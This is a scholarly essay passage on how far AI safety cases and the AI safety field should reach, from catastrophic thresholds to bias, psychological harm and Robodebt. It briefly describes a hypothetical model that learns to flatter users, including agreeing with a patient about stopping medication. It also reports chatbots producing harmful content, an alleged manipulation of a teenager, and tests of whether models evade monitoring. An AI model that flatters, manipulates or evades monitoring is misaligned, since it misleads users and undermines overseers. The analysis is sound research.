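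The point about repair is probably the strongest of the five. A fatal misdiagnosis is as irreversible for the patient as a pandemic is for its victims, but a hospital that learns of one death can withdraw the software and protect the next patient. After a permanent loss of control, it may be impossible to correct the mistake. This is a good reason to demand much stronger arguments before release when the first failure could be unrecoverable, but a weaker reason to demand no argument at all about harms that people can learn from, since somebody still has to suffer those harms first.

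Buhl and colleagues observe that knowledge of frontier AI is concentrated in the companies that build it, although governments have set up institutes to catch up. That supports asking the companies to write the arguments, but it doesn't show that a review of bias would take up the time of people who understand bioweapons. Employment lawyers and statisticians, who are far more numerous, could do most of that review. It would compete with the review of catastrophic risks mainly for managers' attention and for time in the weeks before a release.

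The argument that other laws can handle everyday harms is strongest when a harm has an identifiable victim. A woman rejected by a biased hiring tool can go to a tribunal if she finds out about the bias, but no court could meaningfully compensate the victims of a global pandemic.

A narrow claim leads to definite tests, as the cyber example shows, but it can still be hard to support. Goemans and colleagues suggest that the core difficulty for frontier safety cases may be knowing whether a developer has thought of every way things could go wrong. Buhl and colleagues admit that arguments about dangerous capabilities also leave gaps, including malfunctions in high-risk settings and the diffuse effects of widespread use. A developer could therefore pass every capability test and still overlook a way its system could cause a catastrophe.

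Together, the five premises give developers good reason to make a separate and demanding argument about catastrophes, but much less reason to argue only about catastrophes.

### Does a hazard begin at a threshold?

Feakins and colleagues object that a damage threshold doesn't fit how engineers think about hazards. Their example is a wrongly specified goal, where a system pursues something other than what its designers wanted. Suppose a developer trains a model to win users' approval, and the model learns to flatter people instead of helping them. This usually does little harm, as when the model praises a bad poem. But the same flaw could also lead it to agree with a patient who wants to stop taking his medication, or to assure an engineer that a cracked dam is sound.

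Feakins and colleagues ask when the flaw becomes a hazardous event. They consider several answers: when it causes billions of dollars in damage, when someone could foresee a certain number of deaths, or only when the system is superintelligent and deliberately scheming. They find no consistent answer in the work on frontier safety cases, and ask who is supposed to decide.

The standard definitions support critics of this limit, because they treat severity as a property of the harm, not the hazard. By these definitions, a model that flatters users contains a hazard from the start. A developer that recorded the flaw only once it could kill thousands of people would have missed the chance to gather evidence while the harm was still small.

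The best reply is that a threshold limits only what the safety case claims. Even if the top claim is only that the model won't cause a catastrophe, the developer can still list wrongly specified goals as a hazard, collect the mild cases, and use them to judge whether a severe one could happen. As for who sets the threshold, regulators in other industries have had to pick thresholds too, and theirs range from one death to a hundred. Feakins and colleagues don't seem to object to top claims about catastrophe, because their own sample argument includes one, that the frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact".

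I think this reply succeeds only if developers search for and report mild failures, even though the safety case doesn't cover them.

It also depends on mild and severe failures having something in common. If a model's flattery about poems doesn't help predict how it behaves when dams are involved, the developer has no reason to record the flattery, and the safety case doesn't help people whom the model misleads about small things.

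### Harms that add up

Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets its limit on single events, which creates a different problem. Take the invented software that misreads scans and kills 500 people a year, one at a time. It never causes an event with 1,000 deaths, so it would pass. A model exactly at the limit, with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of killing 1,000 people, has an expected toll of

10⁻⁷ × 1,000 = 0.0001 deaths a year

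The software's toll is five million times higher. Buhl and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example of a use that a developer might declare out of scope. The developer may then have to explain how it will stop people from using the model for diagnosis.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a real example of small harms on a large scale. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated system to find people it had supposedly overpaid in benefits. The system used simple arithmetic and needed no AI model. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were out of work and claiming benefits. The government demanded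 money back from people who could not explain the discrepancy.

Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each on average. The government collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, an average of roughly A$2,000 each.

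Whether Robodebt was a catastrophe depends on how one counts the harm. Each demand was far below any threshold. Treated as a single event, the scheme comes near Clymer and colleagues' "billions of dollars in damages" if one counts the debts claimed, but less so if one counts the money collected. It falls far short of the hundreds of billions in Buhl and colleagues' definition. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, but nobody has suggested a death toll close to 1,000.

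The scheme also shows the limits of putting everyday harms right afterwards. The government could repay most of the money. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that it had already refunded A$707.9 million, had promised to refund the rest, and would pay another A$112 million to settle the case. The 2026 settlement added A$475 million in compensation. But according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* (2026), people who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Nobody can reverse the deaths, and Beach thought no amount of money could make up for the suffering.

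Other laws applied to Robodebt, but they worked slowly. A tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for debts, and the government had received legal advice that the practice was unlawful, yet the scheme continued until November 2019. A safety case might not have stopped it sooner, because officials who carried on despite those rulings could probably have produced a reassuring one.

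Robodebt is better evidence against counting events one at a time. A developer could instead set a limit on the total harm over a year, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) already allows for this. The developer estimates how much harm people would do with and without its AI assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds. The measure can be expected deaths or financial damage per year, so 500 separate deaths count as much as one attack that kills 500. People who want to limit safety cases to large-scale harm could adopt such a total without including discrimination or distress. But they would have to account for the number of users and the benefits, or almost any sufficiently popular product would fail.

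### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Adding up deaths or dollars assumes that each harm stays the same size whatever else happens. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that harms from AI could make one another worse. The paper distinguishes two routes to human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The decisive route is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a goal incompatible with human survival. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it can't withstand a further shock. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

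To illustrate the accumulative route, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. This thought experiment shows at most that such a collapse is conceivable. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to work out where the critical thresholds lie, and accepts that not all social risks have existential implications, so a biased hiring tool isn't an existential threat merely because it is harmful.

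Even so, the accumulative route to catastrophe is hard to address in safety cases that cover one developer at a time. Under Clymer and colleagues' definition, a developer's systems cause a catastrophe only if it would have been unlikely without them. Suppose twenty companies' models each damage public trust a little, and society collapses but would still have collapsed with any nineteen of them. Every company could then truthfully claim that its own systems had not caused a catastrophe. Adding everyday harms to each safety case might not help much, because each company's share could still look tolerable.

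The risks of sudden catastrophe also add up across developers, though in a simpler way. If ten developers each ran an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1%. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to rely on outside assessors, including governments, to judge whether the separate risks from one model add up to an acceptable total. A government would probably have to add up the risks across developers itself, since no single developer has the others' figures.

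## The case for calling every AI harm a safety matter

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) hold that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or deploying AI systems, whatever the size or kind of harm. They think it is a mistake to limit the field to catastrophes, which would exclude research that discovers a hiring tool rejects women or prevents a fatal misdiagnosis.

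Both are philosophers, and they ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, whatever people now mean by the phrase. They think the choice matters because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding, who reads whose work and which experts governments consult.

### Two narrower definitions

One rival definition treats AI safety as the prevention of catastrophes, mostly from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but work as if the catastrophe definition were true. Similarly, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* describes AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, yet the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park concentrated on frontier models.

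Another rival definition treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so research would count only if it used engineering methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is. Nuclear and aviation regulators instead limit the kinds of harm that count as safety matters. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some writers only want AI developers to learn from safety engineers, which is compatible with the broad definition.

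The three definitions sort research differently:

| Research project | Reduces any harm | Prevents catastrophe | Uses safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring how often a hiring tool wrongly rejects women | In | Out | Probably in |
| Arguing that advanced AI would tend to seek power | In | In | Out |
| Drafting licensing rules for the largest models | In | In | Out |
| Detecting unusual inputs to today's medical software | In | In only if it helps prevent future catastrophes | In |

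### The calls for breadth in 2023

Two months before the summit, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) had already asked the government to adopt a broad definition of safety. Their definition, set out in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, covered accidents, misuse, harm in the supply chain (such as poor working conditions) and structural harm (such as a few companies gaining too much economic power). They classed discrimination in sifting job applications as an accident, along with self-driving car crashes.

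Their best argument is that a definition based on extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing system from international governance, including systems already doing harm. They also think a broad approach need not take anything away from work on extreme risks, because measures such as testing before release help with many kinds of harm. Their comparison with other industries is weaker. They suggest that safety in food and air travel protects values people care about, such as keeping food affordable. But the FAA's severity scale doesn't include ticket prices, and few people would call food unsafe because it is expensive.

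The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, made a more political argument in *Science* in 2023. Their central claim, quoted in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), is that, unless stopped, people use advanced digital technologies to enrich themselves and gain power, even when this damages democracy, justice and people's rights. They concluded that making advanced AI safe includes dealing with risks to those values. They also objected to treating safety as a narrowly technical problem. In his summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar asks researchers to study AI systems as parts of larger social systems. On that approach, the same biased hiring tool is more dangerous in a town with one large employer than in a city with hundreds.

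### What unites the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition of AI safety by whether it explains why recognised examples of AI safety research belong to one field and whether it helps to reduce harm.

The first purpose is hard to meet, because a philosophical paper on whether intelligent agents would seek power has little obvious connection with a method for detecting unusual inputs. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, both aim to reduce harm. The narrower aim of preventing catastrophe unites the field less well, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods apply to mild harms as much as to severe ones.

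Some evidence supports this description. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted 2,182 as safety research, even with a narrow definition centred on highly capable systems. Interpretability (the study of how models work inside), attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and alignment training made up 72% of these. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. The count probably understates work on catastrophes, because safety researchers publish much of that work as preprints and blog posts.

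Defenders of the catastrophe definition can reply that a paper's topic doesn't reveal its purpose. Someone may study how a small model works because they hope to detect deception in a much more powerful one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field by its aims, so they can hardly object when a rival does the same. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that the researcher must then also assume that lessons from today's models will carry over to future ones. Two people could run similar experiments, and only the one who already accepted the catastrophe view would bother to defend that assumption and so count as a safety researcher. This complaint about gatekeeping is reasonable, but aims are hard to establish under the broad definition too, since Silva and Oduro found that 37% of the safety abstracts framed no harm.

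Harding and Kirk-Giannini also claim that mild and severe harms have common sources. In their view, language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is the text on which developers trained them. This is true but very general, since the training text also explains why models can write recipes. A developer needs to know whether one change would prevent both harms. Bomb-making instructions are dangerous mainly when they are accurate and someone follows them, whereas hate speech can hurt anyone who reads it. Removing chemistry texts from the training data might therefore prevent the instructions but not the hate speech. Experiments are needed to find out how often mild and severe harms share a more specific cause.

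Even problems with the same cause don't always belong to a single field. Alcohol causes both liver disease and car crashes, but doctors and traffic police need different training. However, anyone designing an alcohol tax should know about both harms.

*Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) offers a better argument for continuity. It describes a mathematical result by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Suppose a person cares about several independent features of the world, but a system optimises only some of them, perhaps because the others are hard to measure. Under mild assumptions, the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad for that person, because the system improves some features at the expense of the others. This result is one formal reason to worry about powerful AI with badly specified goals.

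Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the mathematics stays the same if each feature matters to a different person. The people the developer ignores end up worse off, rather than just missing the benefits. For example, traffic software that minimises drivers' delays and ignores pedestrians could make pedestrians wait longer and longer. Some workshop participants doubted that the result applies to real systems, where the features may not be independent. If impatient pedestrians run into the road and hold up the cars, shorter waits for pedestrians also help drivers.

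### Does the broad label reduce harm?

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects solely by how much they would probably reduce harm. The second considers only projects about future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because the other two discard useful projects before comparing them.

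Put like this, the conclusion is almost true by definition, because a community that ranks every project correctly can't improve the result by excluding some of them. But real committees make mistakes, and restricting the options can help people who choose badly. So the argument needs evidence that the narrow definitions cause people to overlook harm they could have prevented.

Silva and Oduro identify papers showing that filters for toxic language, and even alignment training, can harm racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Developers introduced these measures partly to make models safer, but the researchers who found the damage presented their findings as ethics research. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in terms of safety. Conversely, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that making a model less biased can also make it more useful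 for surveillance, so someone who looked only at bias would see only the improvement.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers have fairly little contact with each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, although about half of the researchers in the network they studied had published in both, judging by the keywords in their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4% of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the other side.

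Harding and Kirk-Giannini want both groups to publish in the same venues and AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh more cautiously favour joint work on shared problems, but think that merging the communities might be undesirable because separate groups can pursue independent ideas. Researchers could follow that advice without agreeing on a definition of safety.

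Harding and Kirk-Giannini also fear that a narrow label lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They cite a 2023 *TIME* article about OpenAI's lobbying in the European Union, which shows that a company can do both, but not that a narrow definition made it easier. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) identifies a more specific problem, which is that developers choose the categories of risk, set the thresholds and judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. A company could do the same with a long list of harms and advertise its results on the easy ones. Fearnley and Habli report a related concern that mixing safety with other desirable properties helps companies pass off general improvements in a model as safety advances. Independent reviewers would probably do more to address these problems than a new definition would.

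A broad label may also have political costs. An undated blog post, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, argues that early safety work on racial and gender bias made it easier for the Trump administration and technology companies to dismiss AI safety, along with worries about unemployment and human extinction, as "wokeness". That may be right, but opponents might have found another reason to dismiss those worries.

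### Would work on catastrophes lose out?

People who fear catastrophes can object that the broad definition may leave less money for preventing disasters, because the same budget would also have to pay for research on bias, privacy and misinformation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. A ranking on merit would still favour it if it reduces harm more effectively than other work, and if it doesn't, they think the money should go elsewhere. They suspect that it doesn't, so they partly agree that its funding would shrink but deny that this would be a loss.

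This reply assumes that somebody can do the ranking. Suppose a funder has £1 million and two proposals. One, a hiring project, would certainly prevent 1,000 unfair rejections. The other would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a million people, but experts disagree about how much. Some say by one in a million, which would avoid one expected death, and others say by one in 10,000, which would avoid 100.

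The funder must also decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death. If it decides on 100, the hiring project is worth ten deaths avoided, which is more than the low estimate for the other project but far less than the high one. Regulators who must divide inspectors between such hazards have the same problem, and they can't use ONR's method of converting everything into a risk of death.

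Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves argue that technical work is much easier to carry out and assess on systems that already exist, which makes the problem worse. If they are right, a committee that ranks proposals on merit may favour work on everyday harms because it can see the results, even when work on catastrophes would prevent more harm. They don't discuss how to correct for this.

Funders don't always need a common scale. A panel can compare unlike proposals by discussion, as research councils do, or it can reserve part of the budget for research on catastrophes and rank proposals within each part. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably dislike reserved budgets, because they think any method other than ranking by harm reduction is likely to be less effective. But their definition doesn't rule them out. A funder can agree that bias research is safety research and still set money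 aside for preventing pandemics.

### What the definition leaves out

Even under the broad definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions about power and legitimacy that have little to do with harm. For example, a government might let an accurate AI system decide who gets parole, without asking parliament. Perhaps no prisoner would be worse off, but citizens could still object that nobody authorised it. Lazar and Nelson's concern for democracy seems to include that objection, so their view differs somewhat from Harding and Kirk-Giannini's.

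Redress also falls mostly outside safety. Compensating Robodebt's victims gives them justice for harm already done, and research on how to pay that compensation fairly would be safety research only if it also aimed to prevent future harm. The same applies to methods that tell rejected applicants what would have changed the decision, if those methods are meant to help applicants challenge it rather than to improve the system.

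Even discrimination may not fit completely under safety. An employer who rejects a woman because of her sex wrongs her, even if she finds a better job the next day and is glad of it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that safety research generally assumes that the outcome in question is harmful and measurable, and that scholars dispute whether fairness can be measured at all.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's largest omission is research on how AI could help people flourish, for instance through new forms of political representation. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which builds partly on Lazar and Nelson, covers both benefits and risks. Anyone deciding whether to release a medical model has to consider the patients it would help, whichever field studies those benefits.

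### One field, many safety cases

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field of research, whereas a safety case is about one system in one setting. Bias research can therefore belong to the field even if a particular safety case never mentions bias. Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) defines AI safety as protection from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, which is closer to what a safety case covers.

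The writer of a safety case still has to choose which harms to cover. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, recommends risk thresholds for each sector and mentions the question of whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. A person can consider exhaust fumes a safety problem and still think they don't belong in a report on a car's brakes.

Fearnley and Habli suggest that the wider meaning of safety could improve safety cases, because developers would have to state which harms they mean. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, shows why developers need to do this. California's proposed SB 1047 dealt mainly with mass casualties and severe financial damage, while the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

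## The case for adding psychological harm but not social injustice

In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) want AI safety to cover psychological harm as well as physical harm. They would leave systemic harm, meaning damage to groups or institutions through unjust social structures, to the wider ethics of AI. Under their definition, a chatbot that deepens a teenager's depression would be a safety problem, while a hiring tool that keeps women out of a profession would be an ethical problem, though any distress it caused would still count as a safety problem.

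The ten University of York researchers think a system has to be safe to be ethically acceptable, but also has to avoid social, political and economic harms. They don't think ethical problems matter less, but they want to keep safety and ethics separate so that researchers know what a safety benchmark should measure and can see when an ethical goal conflicts with safety.

### Why they leave out systemic harm

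Fearnley and colleagues' first argument is that safety engineers have no workable way to identify, analyse or evaluate the risk of systemic harm, which builds up slowly across a whole society and depends on politics, culture and the economy as well as on software. Suppose a language model writes slightly misleading news summaries. An engineer can count the errors, but to estimate the risk to democracy she would have to predict how newspapers, parties and voters will react over many years, which she can't do by testing the model's output.

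The second argument is that if safety includes justice, democracy and personal autonomy, engineers have to prevent almost every undesirable outcome, and the word "safety" no longer has a definite meaning. Fearnley and colleagues quote two commentators in support.

One is the philosopher John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. After the Bletchley Park summit, he remarked in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023) that the governments' declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and colleagues leave out his next sentence, in which he hopes the stretching amounts to an admission that the focus on existential risk was "unduly restrictive". He therefore seems to have partly welcomed the broader meaning.

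The other is the technology journalist Reed Albergotti (2024). In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, he compares AI safety to the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that OSHA also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions. He argues that no single agency could do all that, and that disputes about diversity would make work on bioweapons a partisan issue. In the same article, Alondra Nelson replies that AI safety had a broad meaning from the start and that others are trying to narrow it. She adds that some broader issues, such as young people's mental health and fraud against the elderly, have support in both parties.

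The OSHA comparison is a good argument for dividing up the work. The United States has a separate agency for workplace discrimination, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, so OSHA can ignore the subject without leaving victims unprotected. But the wider ethics of AI is a field of study, so a developer who leaves discrimination to it makes no one in particular responsible. The comparison also weakens Fearnley and colleagues' case for including psychological harm, because an agency that deals only with physical harm would exclude that too.

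### The precedent of social media

Their case for adding psychological harm starts with social media. Researchers have linked it to symptoms of depression, disordered eating and poor body image, and lawmakers responded by including psychological harm in online safety. The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* defines harm as "physical or psychological harm". This includes cumulative harm, such as when an algorithm repeatedly shows someone the same kind of content, and harm that people do to themselves or others because of what they have seen.

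The Act partly accounts for discrimination within these two kinds of harm. If a false rumour about an ethnic minority leads someone to attack one of its members, the injury counts as harm from the rumour. Companies must also manage risks that particularly affect people with a certain characteristic. A regulator can therefore deal with some effects of prejudice without having to measure damage to society.

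As a precedent for AI, though, the Act has gaps. It doesn't define psychological harm, and Fearnley and Habli note that this makes it very hard to determine which risks count. Many chatbots also fall outside the Act. According to the law firm RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), the regulator, Ofcom, considers that the Act applies only to chatbots that let users interact with each other, search the internet or produce pornography. Yet Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that both children and adults use chatbots for companionship. The Act shows that a safety law can include psychological harm, but it gives developers little help in assessing a private conversation with a chatbot.

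### A broad definition and a bow-tie diagram

Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress. The definition includes passing frustration as well as mental illness, because they think requiring a diagnosis would miss much of what users go through. They add that a low threshold for harm doesn't imply a low threshold for calling a system unsafe, since a safe system can still carry some risk.

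The Ministry of Defence's 2023 standard already counts psychological injury, so the proposal departs less from engineering practice than it may seem to. It goes further by including mild distress and by treating mental suffering as important even when nobody is physically hurt. Aviation engineers, by contrast, have studied pilot overload mainly because overloaded pilots react more slowly and may crash.

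Fearnley and colleagues give three sources of psychological harm:

- **Toxic content.** Google's Gemini chatbot answered a question about households headed by grandparents by telling the user to "please die". In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, three chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of prompts. The prompts included phrases such as "thinspiration", so this isn't the rate in ordinary use.
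- **Manipulation.** A company that wants people to keep using its product can train the system to exploit their emotions and biases.
- **Burnout.** Dora is an automated assistant that talks to NHS patients by phone. If it handles all the easy cases, clinicians may see only difficult ones and burn out sooner. The study they cite raises this as a possibility.

To show that existing methods could cope, they draw a bow-tie diagram, a common tool in risk assessment. The engineer puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers go in between. Those on the left should prevent the event, and those on the right should limit the damage afterwards. Their example, read from left to right, is a chatbot that produces toxic content:

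| Cause | Preventive barrier | Event | Reactive barrier | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers don't monitor the system enough | More adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad output | The chatbot produces toxic content | A limit on how much each person can use the chatbot | Minor or major psychological harm |

A fuller diagram would also list conditions that weaken a barrier, such as a rushed release that leaves less time for testing.

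The bow-tie diagram is useful for finding gaps. A usage limit, for example, might protect someone from months of abuse but not from a single cruel message. But the diagram has no probabilities and no scale for comparing frustration with severe depression, so it leaves the hardest parts of a risk assessment undone. An engineer could also draw the same diagram for a biased hiring tool. The event would be rejecting a qualified woman because of her sex, and the cause might be a record of past hiring that favoured men. Comparing rejection rates before release would be a preventive barrier, and having a person review rejections would be a reactive one. If the diagram is evidence that safety methods can handle psychological harm, it is equally good evidence that they can handle this kind of discrimination.

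### An arrest, a refusal and a suicide

Fearnley and colleagues mention that AI systems have led to wrongful arrests, and suppose that the victims suffered psychologically. One of their sources is a news report about a woman who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her after a false facial recognition match. Under their definition, her distress makes this a safety matter, but her loss of liberty doesn't. A calmer person held for the same time would have suffered less harm by that definition, or perhaps none. If the software misidentified Black women more often, the assessment would include their additional distress but not the unequal treatment.

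A similar problem arises when software wrongly rejects a disability claim and nobody at the benefits office can explain why. Rebera and colleagues (2025) use the term "hermeneutic harm" for the pain of being unable, over a long period, to make sense of an event in one's life. The term fits the claimant's pain well, and that pain is psychological harm under Fearnley and colleagues' definition. But a correct refusal can hurt as much as a wrong one, and someone who never finds out that she was entitled to the money may feel no distress. An engineer who aimed only to reduce distress might therefore rewrite the refusal letter without fixing the error.

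The proposal works best for the third case. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after long daily conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, alleging that the chatbot had worsened his isolation and depression and manipulated him into taking his own life. The company denied this. A death is a physical harm, so the traditional definition already covers it. But a developer that also counted isolation and depression as harms would have reason to look for them among all its users before anyone died. The cause of these harms would still be hard to establish because, as Fearnley and Habli report, heavy reliance on chatbots may be a result of depression as well as a risk factor for it.

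### Loss of control has the same problem

The argument from method may exclude too much, including loss of control of an AI system. Loss of control has no accident record, could develop gradually, and depends on how governments and companies behave and on which abilities future models have. Fearnley and colleagues argue that largely the same features make systemic harm impossible to assess. Fearnley and Habli themselves group existential risk with systemic injustice, as two new kinds of concern that work on AI has brought into the concept of safety.

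Fearnley and colleagues could answer that loss of control involves the right kind of harm because it might kill people. That is true, but their first argument is about what engineers can assess, not kinds of harm. They could also say that developers can break the problem into parts, for example by testing whether today's models can evade monitoring. But researchers can break up systemic harm in the same way. Although they can't measure a chatbot's effect on democracy, they can test whether it gives wrong information about how to vote.

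Another possible answer is that loss of control would be so terrible that even poor methods are worth using. But then severity is the criterion for what belongs in safety, and some systemic harms are severe too.

The argument is more convincing as a description of current tools. It gives a developer good reason not to put a number on the risk to democracy. The FAA doesn't put a number on crew mistakes either, but it still treats them as a safety matter. These tools can also improve. Fearnley and colleagues point out that safety engineers worked with outside specialists when they began to assess environmental damage, and recommend that they now work with mental health professionals in the same way. That precedent could also support working with sociologists.

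### Some discrimination is easy to count

The argument from method also does not account for how easily researchers can measure some discrimination. Fearnley and colleagues' examples of systemic harm include both the erosion of democratic norms and racial bias in access to healthcare. They describe a well-known classification by Renee Shelby and colleagues, which separates harm to society at large from cases where a system denies opportunities to marginalised groups or fails more often for them. Harm to society at large is hard to assess, but researchers can often count lost opportunities and failures.

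Discrimination can be easier to measure than psychological harm. Suppose a researcher submits 1,000 CVs to a hiring tool twice, once with men's names and once with women's. If the tool shortlists 300 CVs with men's names and 240 with women's, she has learned in an afternoon that the names alone account for the difference of 60. To learn whether a chatbot had made 1,000 people more depressed, she would need questionnaires, a comparison group and several months. People can also record discrimination case by case. In work summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase list discriminatory hiring and racist healthcare decisions alongside car accidents as harms linked to AI.

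Fearnley and colleagues could reply that the count shows only a difference in outcomes, and that calling the difference unjust requires a view about fairness and about how large a gap is acceptable. But engineers also need a view about how much distress is acceptable. So Fearnley and colleagues' first argument supports leaving out diffuse effects, such as declining trust in elections, but not discrimination by a single system against job applicants.

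The overload argument doesn't rule out adding discrimination either, because a list of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and discriminatory) would still be short. Their low threshold for distress could let in more harms, since people also get upset when they lose a job to automation, discover that a company has leaked their data or realise they have believed false news.

### Injustice as a cause of harm

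Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, give a view from within the profession that is more flexible about injustice. They wrote it for the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, and both later co-wrote *Risk of What?*, so the two papers aren't independent. They compare five possible scopes for AI safety, using six scenarios:

| Scenario | Narrowest scope that includes it |
|---|---|
| A self-driving car misreads stop signs and crashes | Traditional: physical and psychological harm to people, and physical damage to property and the environment |
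| Health screening does at least as well as existing services, but works less well for patients with dark skin | Refined: also considers other harms, such as unequal treatment, where the final outcome is physical, psychological or environmental |
| A diagnostic aid weakens trust in doctors' judgement | Direct causes: also covers other harms that lead directly to those outcomes |
| AI-generated fake news weakens confidence in independent regulators | Indirect causes: also covers other harms that contribute to those outcomes |
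| A sentencing system makes racially biased recommendations | Broad: every ethical, legal, social, political and economic harm |
| AI-generated posts weaken confidence in election results | Broad |

Habli and McDermid find the traditional scope too narrow and fear that the broad one would overwhelm current methods, so they prefer the scope that includes indirect causes. Engineers would still try to prevent physical, psychological and environmental harm, and would investigate discrimination or misinformation when it could contribute to that harm. The 2023 defence standard treats reliability the same way. Under this scope, a biased screening tool would be a safety matter, but a biased hiring tool would be one only if its decisions could make people ill or distressed.

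They say the last two scenarios might fall within their preferred scope, but that the direct impact is harder to establish. This doubt is strange in the case of sentencing, because a biased recommendation can add years to a prison term, and prison can damage a person's mental health. Eight months later, in *Risk of What?*, they and their co-authors thought it reasonable to suppose that wrongful arrest and imprisonment cause psychological harm. By that reasoning, a racially biased sentencing system is also a safety problem.

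## The case for separate arguments inside one safety case

Habli and colleagues would keep safety and fairness in one document but argue for them separately. Their Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument divides a safety case into self-contained modules, each with its own claims and evidence that other modules can rely on. The top module covers ethics, the next covers the safety of the whole system, and the lowest cover the AI models inside it.

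### Ethics, system and model

The ethics module's overall claim is that using the system for its intended purpose and in its intended setting is ethically acceptable. Four principles support this claim: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Safety comes up under several of them. For example, a nurse who can't overrule software loses some autonomy, and patients lose a protection, because developers often count on staff to catch the software's mistakes.

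In the system module, the writer argues that the whole system, including the people and equipment around the AI model, is safe enough throughout its working life. The argument has to cover both the conditions the designers had in mind and others, such as a child arriving at a clinic whose software is meant for adults.

The module for a model trained for one purpose contains the claim that the model meets the safety requirements passed down from the system module. Habli and colleagues describe a model that recommends treatment for sepsis. Sudden changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can seriously harm patients. The first version of the model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. Researchers then altered the model's inputs and penalised large changes during training, and the rate fell to 8%, which is still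 more than twice the clinicians' rate. A reviewer can trace this change in training back to the injury it was meant to prevent.

Nobody can derive the requirements for a general-purpose model from a single use, so the claim is that the model's capabilities don't cause unacceptable outcomes. The writer supports this claim for each capability by showing either that the model can't cause the outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues built this module by redrawing the four types of argument in Clymer and colleagues' catastrophe-only safety case, which becomes one part of the broader case. They call the work on catastrophic risks essential, but want developers to connect it to the harm that can occur when someone builds the model into a product.

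### A fair distribution

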